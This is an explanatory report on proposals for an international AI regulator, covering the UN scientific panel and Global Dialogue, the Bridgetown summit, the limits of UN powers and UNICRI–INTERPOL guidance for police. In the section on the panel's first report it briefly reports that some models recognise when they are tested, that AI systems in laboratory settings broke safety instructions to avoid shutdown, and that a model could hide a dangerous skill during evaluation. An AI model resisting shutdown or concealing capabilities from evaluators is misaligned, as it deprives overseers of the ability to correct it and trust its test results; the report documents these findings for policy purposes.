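# Proposals for an international body to monitor and regulate AI development: what exists, what has stalled, and why

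## What an international AI regulator would be

An international AI regulator would be an intergovernmental organisation, a permanent body created by agreement between states, with the power to set rules for developers of advanced AI and to act when a developer breaks them. No such organisation exists, and no international official can currently enter a data centre, demand a company's test results or stop a training run. Since 2023, the UN Secretary-General, heads of government, scientists and the heads of AI companies have asked for a global body of some kind. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not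 help to work out the details.

Proposals for a global AI body range from a forum or scientific panel to an inspectorate. A government willing to join a forum may refuse to let inspectors in.

### Frontier models and training compute

The proposals concern a small class of systems called frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Developers train these models by running enormous amounts of text and other data through them and adjusting their internal numbers along the way. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. It appeals to lawmakers as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

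California wrote the measure into law in September 2025, in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lists the conditions: the model must be general in its output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and its developer must have used a broad data set and more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That number is a one followed by 26 zeros. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit of account, performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so a single chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold and 100,000 chips about twelve days. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of some 1.7 million H100s for all purposes, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*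 (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the industry's computing power.)

Training compute can help a regulator decide which models to examine, but it is a crude measure of how dangerous they are, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest run it knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold therefore covers more developers each year. Companies have also learned to improve a model after its main training run, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a period in which that work brought comparable gains with far less compute.

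Few organisations can afford to work at this scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025, including 87 from industry and one from academia. The United States produced 50 and China 30, followed by South Korea with five. The hardware is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so an inspector would often have to deal with both the company that trains the model and the company that owns the machines.

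The cooperation of the United States and China would let a regulator reach nearly all frontier AI development, even if most of the UN's other 191 members stayed out. A regulator that every state but those two joined would have very little to inspect. Nighat Dad, who has sat on a UN expert panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a small group of companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, can slow the technology down.

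### Seven functions

A global body could do seven kinds of work on AI, which the table below lists from least to most intrusive. The closest thing to an official list is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the interim report of the UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts convened that year by Secretary-General António Guterres. The report also lists seven functions, ranked by "institutional hardness", and divides them into 15 subfunctions, with a guess at how long each would take to set up. The table's last column gives the report's closest match for each kind of work.

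| Function | What the body does | Example from another field | Closest UN subfunction (2023) and time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | Brings governments together to talk | The yearly UN climate conference | Convening and international learning: 6–12 months |
| Scientific assessment | Reviews the evidence and publishes a judgement on it | The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Horizon scanning: 6–12 months |
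| Standard-setting | Writes technical rules for states or companies to adopt | Aviation standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Standard setting: 12–24 months |
| Monitoring | Keeps collecting information about what developers or states are doing | The World Health Organization's disease surveillance | Monitoring and verification: over 36 months |
| Verification | Checks, by means that do not rest on trust alone, whether a party keeps an agreed rule | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Monitoring and verification: over 36 months |
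| Licensing | Grants or refuses permission before an activity begins | The International Seabed Authority's contracts for exploring the deep-sea floor | None |
| Enforcement | Imposes a cost on a party that has broken a rule | UN sanctions | Enforcement: over 36 months |

Each successive row of the table describes a body that reaches further into a developer's affairs. A conference needs nothing from a company. A scientific panel can work from published material, but developers now publish less. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now also the least transparent, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest systems. Monitoring requires facts that only the developer holds. Verification requires that an outsider can check those facts, perhaps inside the data centre, and under licensing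 the developer must wait for approval.

States can give an international body some regulatory powers and not others. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, but national authorities license the reactors. Nearly all states adopt ICAO's aviation standards, although the Chicago Convention, its founding treaty, lets a state depart from them if it notifies ICAO of the difference. *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog essay by the international lawyer Jianyun Huang, attributes the high level of compliance to the fact that other states can see these departures, rather than to sanctions.

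The advisory body had a wider purpose than restraint. Two of its seven functions, helping people to use AI for economic and social benefit and pooling data, computing power and talent, would spread the technology, so they have no row in the table. Licensing is absent from its list. Even its hard end is softer than the labels suggest. Under "enforcement" the UN AI Advisory Body put mutual reassurance schemes, information sharing, dispute resolution and liability rules, and it went no further than to say that it could not rule out a need for binding norms and enforcement at the global level. Where it did call for binding norms, it expected member states to enforce them. (The exception to all this mildness is a subfunction for emergencies, which includes "off-switches" under collective control.)

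Some of the advisory body's timelines are debatable. It listed "risk classification" as research that would take six to twelve months, but the work includes grading upcoming models on a scale from low risk to "untenable", which nobody can do unless companies show them unreleased models. Its estimate for verification and enforcement looks sounder. It expected both to take more than 36 months from December 2023, which means after December 2026, so their absence today does not mean a deadline was missed.

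### Monitoring and regulation

Calls for a body to "monitor and regulate" AI combine two legally distinct activities. Monitoring is the ongoing collection of information. Regulation means setting rules that developers must follow, with consequences for breaking them. A few cases are hard to classify as one or the other.

The UN's new scientific panel publishes reports on the risks of AI, but it sets no rules, and developers face no penalty for ignoring its reports. Such a body barely counts as monitoring AI development if its members only read what is already public. It begins to count once companies regularly supply it with information, as the UN AI Advisory Body wanted. Published advice can still become law. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, issues recommendations that it cannot compel anyone to follow, but Völkerrechtsblog notes that they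 gain practical authority when states write them into national regulation. In such cases, the state is the regulator rather than the international body.

A body that receives voluntary incident reports from companies is harder to classify. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute, suggested to Stokel-Walker that international action might be achievable on detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Such a body would fully count as a monitor but not as a regulator, because developers could withhold reports without breaking a rule. In California, by contrast, SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to law enforcement if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) records civil penalties for violations. A voluntary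 system could use the same form, but it would receive reports mostly from candid developers and would have no good way to tell whether a company that sent none was safe or withholding them. That seems a serious weakness if the aim is to find the worst cases.

The European Union regulates foreign firms, with large international effects, but it is not an international regulator in the sense used here. It makes law for its own territory, as a state does, and countries outside it never agreed to its rules and have no vote on them. Its General Data Protection Regulation made compliance with EU privacy rules a condition of access to the European market, and companies and governments far away adjusted. That leverage depends on the market, so a developer that sells nothing in Europe, or keeps its strongest model for its own use, has little to lose there. The EU's AI Act may not have the same effect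 abroad. According to Völkerrechtsblog, its hoped-for influence on practice elsewhere "has yet to materialize".

### Where the power would come from

A national regulator gets its powers from a legislature. There is no world legislature, so an international body has only its mandate, the tasks and powers that states have given it, and it normally holds those powers only over the states that agreed. States usually grant a mandate by treaty. In most cases, signing a treaty does not bind a state to its terms unless the state later ratifies it under its own constitution, so a government can sign in good faith and never become a party. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present.

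AI requires a further step because treaties of this kind place duties on states, and most AI developers are companies. For an international official to obtain test results from a company in California, the United States would have to join the treaty and then, in all likelihood, pass or apply a domestic law requiring the company to hand them over.

The existing UN cannot easily solve this problem. The UN Charter lets the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, discuss nearly anything and make recommendations. Most Assembly resolutions create no legal duty, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* explains; the main exceptions concern the UN's internal affairs. The Assembly decides the budget and how much each member pays, and it may establish subsidiary organs, which is how it created the scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance in August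 2025. It could set up an office called "AI regulator" and pay the staff, but it could not give that office a right to enter a building in Texas or Inner Mongolia, because the Assembly has no such right itself and Article 2 of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state.

That bar has an exception for enforcement measures of the Security Council. The Council has 15 members, and under Article 25 all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. If it finds a threat to the peace, it can order economic sanctions, cut communications or authorise force. It can also, in effect, legislate. AllAboutLaw's *Are UN resolutions legally enforceable?* gives the example of Resolution 1373, a set of counter-terrorism measures that the Council passed unanimously after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that bound every member state. Lawyers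 disagree about which resolutions are binding. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counts only those under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace. The German parliament's research service takes a broader view and quotes the World Court's reasoning that Article 25 would be superfluous if only enforcement decisions were binding.

On paper, the UN Security Council could declare that some kinds of AI training threaten the peace, order every state to halt them and create a subsidiary body to monitor compliance. No state would have to ratify the decision, and most would not have to consent to it. But it would need nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Nearly all frontier development takes place in China and the United States, so either could veto a regulator meant to oversee its own companies.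 The General Assembly could outvote them, but its vote would not bind them.

The Secretary-General has less power than either organ. The Charter describes the holder of the post as the UN's "chief administrative officer", who also performs the functions that the Assembly, the Council and certain other organs assign. When reporters asked Guterres about an AI agency on 12 June 2023, he favoured a body inspired by the IAEA, according to the UN transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He praised the IAEA as a knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". Asked how he envisaged the new body, he replied that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". He did appoint advisers, which he could do on his own authority. Article 59 of the Charter provides that the UN shall, where appropriate, initiate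 negotiations "among the states concerned" to create a new specialised agency, but those states would still have to agree on a text and ratify it.

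## Assessment and dialogue: what the United Nations has built

The United Nations has set up two standing institutions for AI since 2023, a scientific panel and a yearly conference. Neither can require anything of a developer. Guterres had at first hoped for more. In June 2023 he supported an IAEA-like body, and on 18 July he told the Security Council, at its first debate on AI, that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity. He offered three models for it: the IAEA, ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Of these, the IPCC most resembles what governments have agreed to so far.

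### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

Guterres convened his High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 and asked it to consider what a new AI agency might do, what form it might take and how soon it could be set up. The body held 18 specialist sessions with more than 500 experts and received more than 250 written submissions. Its final report, published in September 2024, discussed an agency in its last pages but did not recommend creating one.

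The UN AI Advisory Body did not recommend an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, saying that nobody had yet made the case for one and that member states had not shown "much appetite" for "an expensive new organization". Its judgment of member states' appetite was fair. Its claim that nobody had made the case is harder to assess, because the advisers had also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Their interim report had put verification and enforcement more than three years away, so an agency with those powers would have fallen outside that limit however strong the case for it.

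The advisers also doubted the comparison with nuclear energy. The IAEA rests on a bargain in which states share the peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for guarantees that nobody will use it to make more weapons. Nuclear weapons need particular materials, are expensive and are hard to hide, while the advisers expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. But training a frontier model still takes tens of thousands of chips in very large buildings, so the comparison works better for developing AI than for using it.

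The advisers did say that states might need an institution with the harder powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They named three possible triggers: the prospect of systems that nobody can control or contain, the release of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the models of 2024. They also warned that with a technology this fast and opaque, governments that wait for a threat to appear may find that "any response will come too late". That is a good argument for agreeing on the triggers beforehand and assigning somebody to watch for them. The advisers suggested that a scientific panel could commission research on the question.

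### What governments agreed in 2024 and 2025

While the advisers worked, the General Assembly passed its first two resolutions devoted to AI. In March 2024, the United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July, China led the second, on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and neither created an institution or imposed duties on developers.

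The institutions came from the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that governments annexed to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future, on 22 September 2024. In the compact, they decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. They took another eleven months to settle the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025, again without a vote.

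The panel and the dialogue were two of the seven recommendations in the advisers' report, and governments trimmed both.

| | What the advisers proposed in 2024 | What the General Assembly created in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's output | A yearly report, quarterly research digests and special reports on new risks | One yearly report, with thematic briefs if the panel sees a need |
| Research on when the world would need an agency | A possible task for the panel | Not mentioned |
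| Policy dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| AI incidents that overwhelm a state's agencies | Governments share them voluntarily at the dialogue | Not mentioned |
| Staff | A new AI office in the UN Secretariat | Existing UN staff, plus donations |

Of these cuts, the loss of incident-sharing matters most for monitoring, because even a voluntary scheme would have given the UN a regular supply of facts that governments and companies had not already published. No UN body is responsible for answering the advisers' question of whether AI has reached a point at which an agency becomes necessary.

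### How the Scientific Panel works

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government delegates. The Secretary-General runs an open call for candidates and recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. More than 2,600 people applied for the first term, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). UN employees may not serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. China and the United States, whose companies develop nearly all frontier models, therefore hold four of the 40 seats between them. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace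 Prize.

The Panel's main product is a yearly summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and members may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The limits on the Panel are strict:

- It synthesises and analyses existing research. The resolution gives it no right to test a model, to question a company or to see unpublished results.
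- Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The members can describe a danger and the known ways of reducing it, but they cannot tell governments which to choose.
- It may not deal with military AI. The dialogue has the same restriction.

The military exclusion is awkward because general-purpose models do not have separate civilian and military versions. The UN's own advisers had pointed this out when they compared AI with aviation and shipping, where civilian and military uses are easy to separate.

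The Panel is supposed to serve 193 states, but its funding base is narrow. The General Assembly gave it no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to find staff within existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate, on condition that the UN publishes the contributions. In its first report, the Panel thanks four donors, without whom it "would not have been able" to do its work: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation.

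### The vote on the members

Governments had created the Panel by consensus but split over its membership. On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list, objecting that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe voted in favour.

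The United States complained about the UN's competence rather than about the scientists. Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, who, it said, had close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, Ukraine could not reject only one of them, so it abstained. The British representative urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, because governments would use the reports only if they trusted them.

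The first report addresses such worries in general terms. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content, even though UN University pays and manages them. The members hold a "broad consensus" on the text, and no member has to endorse every point. These arrangements do not settle Ukraine's objection. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, both as candidates and after appointment. It does not specify which conflicts would disqualify them, so an employee of a state bank or an AI company can serve after declaring the connection.

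Some such members are probably unavoidable because much of the expertise on frontier AI is inside companies. As a safeguard, 40 people from almost as many countries have to accept the text, which makes it difficult for one government or firm to control a finding. One member can more easily weaken a finding, and outsiders cannot judge how often that happens without the published procedures that Britain asked for.

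### What the first report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report's central warning is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the safeguards around them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) uses test scores to show how fast AI is improving. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best result rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel also cites an estimate that the length of the software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The report's pages on how little governments can find out for themselves are more useful to a would-be regulator,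 because these figures were already well known in the field.

Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some laws require disclosures, but the Panel writes that without the kind of independent assessment that drugs and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Several leading developers hold back models that exceed a level of risk they define themselves, and no outsider verifies that they have applied that limit.

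The tests are becoming less reliable as evidence. A model may have memorised the answers during training, and on many standard tests the best models score so close to 100% that the results no longer separate them. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and AI systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A model that combined these abilities could hide a dangerous skill during an evaluation. The Panel concludes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems. This finding is close to the first trigger on the advisers' list, the prospect of systems that nobody can control, though the Panel had no mandate to make the connection.

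Most governments could do little with better information. The Panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they decide, but may get it too late for the decision to help.

The Panel's mandate rules out prescriptions, so it can state the dilemma but cannot tell governments how much uncertainty to accept before they act. Individuals have spoken more freely. Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Guterres went further and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

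### The International AI Safety Report and the climate panel

The International AI Safety Report, an international scientific review that Bengio also chairs, predates the Panel. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. About a hundred experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide on the text. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, provides the secretariat.

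The two reviews draw on much of the same research. The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, its dangers and how to manage them. The UN Panel must also cover schools, farming, jobs, languages and human rights, which leaves less room for frontier risks. The UN Panel has a political advantage because every UN member, including many with no part in the Bletchley process, could nominate candidates and vote on the list. A government that distrusts a report run from London has less reason to dismiss one by scientists appointed by 117 states.

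Both follow the example of the IPCC, which two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up in 1988. The IPCC also reviews published research and does not make policy recommendations. The main difference is who approves the result. Delegates from the IPCC's 195 member governments go through each summary for policymakers line by line before it can be published. This is slow, and a full round of reports takes five to seven years. It also gives governments a chance to soften the wording. But a government that has approved a summary cannot easily disown the science in it at the next climate negotiation.

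For AI, states did the opposite: they vote on the scientists' appointment and leave the text to them. The Panel could therefore publish within months, which was necessary because a five-year-old assessment of AI would be useless. But no government has accepted its findings, and its report carries a disclaimer that the contents do not represent the views of the UN, so a state that dislikes a conclusion can treat it as the opinion of 40 individuals.

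### The first Global Dialogue

The Panel presented its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Companies, universities and civil society groups attended alongside governments. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the meeting. Tammsaar hoped it would spark a "San Francisco moment" for AI, a reference to the city where 50 states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

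Under resolution 79/325, the Dialogue is a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing experience, and its two co-chairs produce a non-binding written summary. CADE lists the summary's recurring themes as unequal access to AI between countries, investment in computing power and skills, human rights, child protection and international cooperation. The summary also contains calls to help developing countries shape and govern AI as well as use it.

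In January 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed that the Dialogue work towards a roadmap with annexes. The Panel and national regulators would together write the first annex, a common framework for testing frontier models that included thresholds for disclosure and minimum transparency requirements. The Geneva meeting did not produce this framework, which would have been a first step from assessment to standard-setting.

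The consultations before the meeting help to explain why. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, and ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' preference is reasonable for most of them, because a country with no frontier developer has nobody to restrain. Its more immediate problem is that it cannot afford the technology or check whether an imported system works in its own languages. China's representative had also asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". A UN majority that could act without the great powers would therefore not necessarily begin by regulating frontier models.

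The Dialogue included countries that earlier talks had left out. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This cannot be literally true, because the General Assembly had already adopted several resolutions on AI. But the UN AI Advisory Body found that a similar number of countries, 118, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The claim is plausible if it refers only to initiatives of that kind, and it is then the strongest argument for holding such talks at the UN.

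The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly may decide at that review whether the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. The review is the first scheduled opportunity to strengthen, weaken or end the two institutions.

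### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres called for action without waiting for the review. In September 2026, when the Security Council took up AI again, he warned that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026). On 23 November, with five weeks left in office, he and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted an AI safety summit in Bridgetown. There he called on states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

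His proposed contents, according to allAfrica, are shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone. On paper, this covers several functions of a regulator. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had lowered expectations three days earlier. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said of the proposal in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems.

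Independent oversight of advanced models is hard to reconcile with a voluntary framework, because an overseer needs access to the models and such a framework obliges no company to grant it. Guterres may have meant oversight by national bodies, or by expert evaluators whom companies invite in. He had asked for less than in 2023, when he favoured a new agency, although his warnings had since become more urgent. Three years of listening to member states may have made him more realistic.

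The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) summarises it as an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also suggested regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. These proposals address a shortage of capacity in poorer countries but do not limit frontier developers. According to World Bank figures cited by Gill, high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber and similar incidents, while low-income countries have six.

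The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and governments did not adopt the framework, set a deadline for it or name an overseer. The discussions left out military uses. The United States sent a senior diplomat and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend, but neither country made any commitments. Participants did urge support for a separate initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which Norway and Finland had launched and 32 states had already signed. Mottley was blunter than the summit's conclusions, agreeing that a frontier company should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency. She wanted that switch to be a condition of sale, which a government could try to secure by contract or national law without waiting for a treaty.

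Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his one-year deadline will fall in his successor's term. States had not chosen the successor when the summit met. Guterres said he would advise that person that humanity must control AI properly to keep "control of our world". The successor need not adopt the proposal, but will supervise the UN staff who support the Panel and the Dialogue, and will recommend the Panel's next members when the present terms end in February 2029.

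### Does assessment lead to regulation?

Supporters of the UN's approach expect agreement on the facts to help governments agree on rules. The UN AI Advisory Body drew this lesson from the IPCC, arguing that governments need a shared scientific understanding before they will accept a common policy. The history of climate negotiations partly supports this. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, preceded the UN climate convention of 1992, and its second preceded the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emissions limits for richer countries. But the United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew from it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 obliges states to submit plans for cutting emissions but lets them choose their own targets. After almost four decades of respected assessments, no international body can order a power station to close. Assessment seems to help governments reach a treaty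 when they are already inclined to negotiate, but it has done much less to make them accept an authority over their own industries.

The AI Panel is also in a weaker position because independent evidence about its subject is harder to get. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission, but the best evidence about an unreleased AI model is on its developer's computers. Because the Panel may only synthesise existing research, it depends on what companies choose to publish or what outside researchers can learn from released models.

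Even so, a future regulator could use much of what the Panel supplies. It would need agreed terms, a ranking of risks and a list of the ways current tests fail, and it could start from the Panel's reports instead of negotiating each point among governments. It could also recruit from scientists who have worked together across political blocs. The Panel also argues in its report for greater access to models. Some methods for detecting dishonesty inside a model require data that only the developer holds, the report notes, so outsiders can use them on closed models only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access.

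The Panel also lacks powers that a regulator would need. Companies do not have to answer its questions, report incidents to it or delay a release while it studies a model, and it could not punish them for refusing. The General Assembly could fill some of these gaps in the review that begins in late 2027. It could add incident-sharing to the Dialogue, ask the Panel to consider when an agency becomes necessary, or let members receive test results in confidence. The Assembly cannot bind companies, so they would still decide whether to send any results.

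## Guidance for police: the UNICRI and INTERPOL work

In September 2017 UNICRI, a UN research institute, signed an agreement with the Netherlands to open a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague. This was nine years before the UN's scientific panel on AI published a report. Newspapers described the centre as a UN body that would monitor AI. Its best-known work since then has been with INTERPOL, advising police forces on how to choose and use AI.

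### What UNICRI and INTERPOL are

The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) dates from 1968 and is based in Turin. It conducts research, trains officials and helps governments improve their policies on crime and justice. It has no inspectors and cannot make law.

INTERPOL, the International Criminal Police Organization, is separate from the UN and had 194 member countries in 2019. It trains officers and runs databases and secure channels through which national police forces exchange information. It can circulate a country's request to find and detain a suspect, but it does not make arrests itself, and each of the other countries decides how to respond.

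Neither UNICRI nor INTERPOL can require a state to pass a law on AI, stop a police force from buying a system, or demand test results from the company that built it.

### The Centre in The Hague

UNICRI started a programme on AI and robotics in the mid-2010s. Some of its first events were about weapons, including two sessions at meetings of the Chemical Weapons Convention's member states. In September 2016 UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, announced that a permanent centre would follow. UNICRI said the aim was to improve understanding of the technology's "risk-benefit duality", and it planned training, expert meetings, conferences and workshops for policymakers.

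The press made this sound more like supervision. DutchNews.nl ran the headline *UN to set up AI and robot monitoring station in The Hague* (2017), and *Robots could destabilise world through war and unemployment, says UN* (Boffey, 2017), in the Guardian, described a headquarters that would monitor AI and predict threats. UNICRI (2017) also used the word "monitor" in its announcement of the agreement, which said the Centre would "monitor global developments", build a network of experts and contribute to policy.

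But the Centre had no right to information from any developer. DutchNews.nl reported that it would open with a staff of two or three. Irakli Beridze, the UNICRI adviser who went on to head it, told a Dutch newspaper that the Centre did not want to argue for "a ban or a brake" on technology, but he promised concrete projects and said it would not be a "talking club".

The Centre's money came from the Dutch foreign ministry, the city of The Hague and 1QBit, a Canadian software company that UNICRI called its strategic partner. UNICRI (2019) names all three in its account of the Centre's formal launch at the Peace Palace in July 2019. In 2017 Beridze had talked about mass unemployment and the UN's development goals as well as crime, but by the launch the Centre had narrowed its purpose to studying AI "from the perspective of crime, justice and security". This was sensible, since a handful of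 people at a crime research institute had little chance of covering all of AI, and police forces were asking for help.

### The first Singapore meeting and the 2019 report

UNICRI's cooperation with INTERPOL began in early 2018 and led to a small meeting in Singapore on 11 and 12 July. The resulting report, INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement* (2019), counts 47 participants: 25 from law enforcement agencies in 13 countries, 14 from industry, five from universities and three from civil society. The list of participants includes no police force from the United States, China, Africa or Latin America.

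Each police delegation brought a poster about an AI project that its country was developing or might develop. The participants then sorted their projects into four stages:

| Stage | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 4 | Software to spot stolen or suspicious vehicles |
| Prototype | 9 | Forecasting of political protests and crime; perimeter patrol robots |
| Evaluation | 11 | Predictive policing; drones that patrol prisons and borders |
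| Approved for use | 2 | A program that finds legally privileged documents; a system that predicts where and when crime will occur |

The stages record only how close a project is to deployment. Software to forecast political protests, which could help a government suppress dissent, is in the same row as machine translation of audio, which mostly saves time. "Approved for use" means that a country's own authorities had approved the system. In a separate chapter on ethics, INTERPOL and UNICRI asked for fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, but they did not assess any of the 26 projects against them.

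INTERPOL and UNICRI based their account of the threats on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 study by 26 researchers, which divides attacks into three kinds. Digital attacks include tailored phishing messages and the automated discovery of software flaws. Political attacks include fake news and face-swapped video, which might also lead courts to doubt genuine evidence. Physical attacks include armed drones that recognise faces. INTERPOL and UNICRI admitted that police had so far found little use of AI by criminals, but expected to see more as the technology became cheaper. The cases they gave were about drones, one of which had carried a radioactive source to the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office.

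In their 2020 report, UNICRI and INTERPOL described a case in which fraudsters imitated the voice of an energy company's chief executive and persuaded a colleague to transfer a large sum. They called it the first noted criminal use of a deepfake.

The 2019 recommendations were mostly about helping police catch up. Participants recommended that police forces share their experiences, train their staff, run more pilot projects, hire AI specialists and become "smart buyers". They also wanted somebody to study new crimes that use AI and to clarify the legal and ethical limits on collecting data. They did not propose that police refrain from any particular use of AI.

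### Why the police got a toolkit

A second meeting followed in Singapore in July 2019. *Towards Responsible AI Innovation* (McCarthy and Eira, 2020) combined an account of it with a survey of what AI could do for police. Some of the projects tried to reduce intrusion. Police in Oslo, for instance, were testing a system that covered faces in surveillance footage with cartoon characters or emoji, so that analysts could look for street fights or vandalism without identifying passers-by. Other passages were more promotional. The report called it "promising" that software might reconstruct a person's face or whole body from a voice recording, though it listed practical difficulties and warned that courts were some way from accepting the technique.

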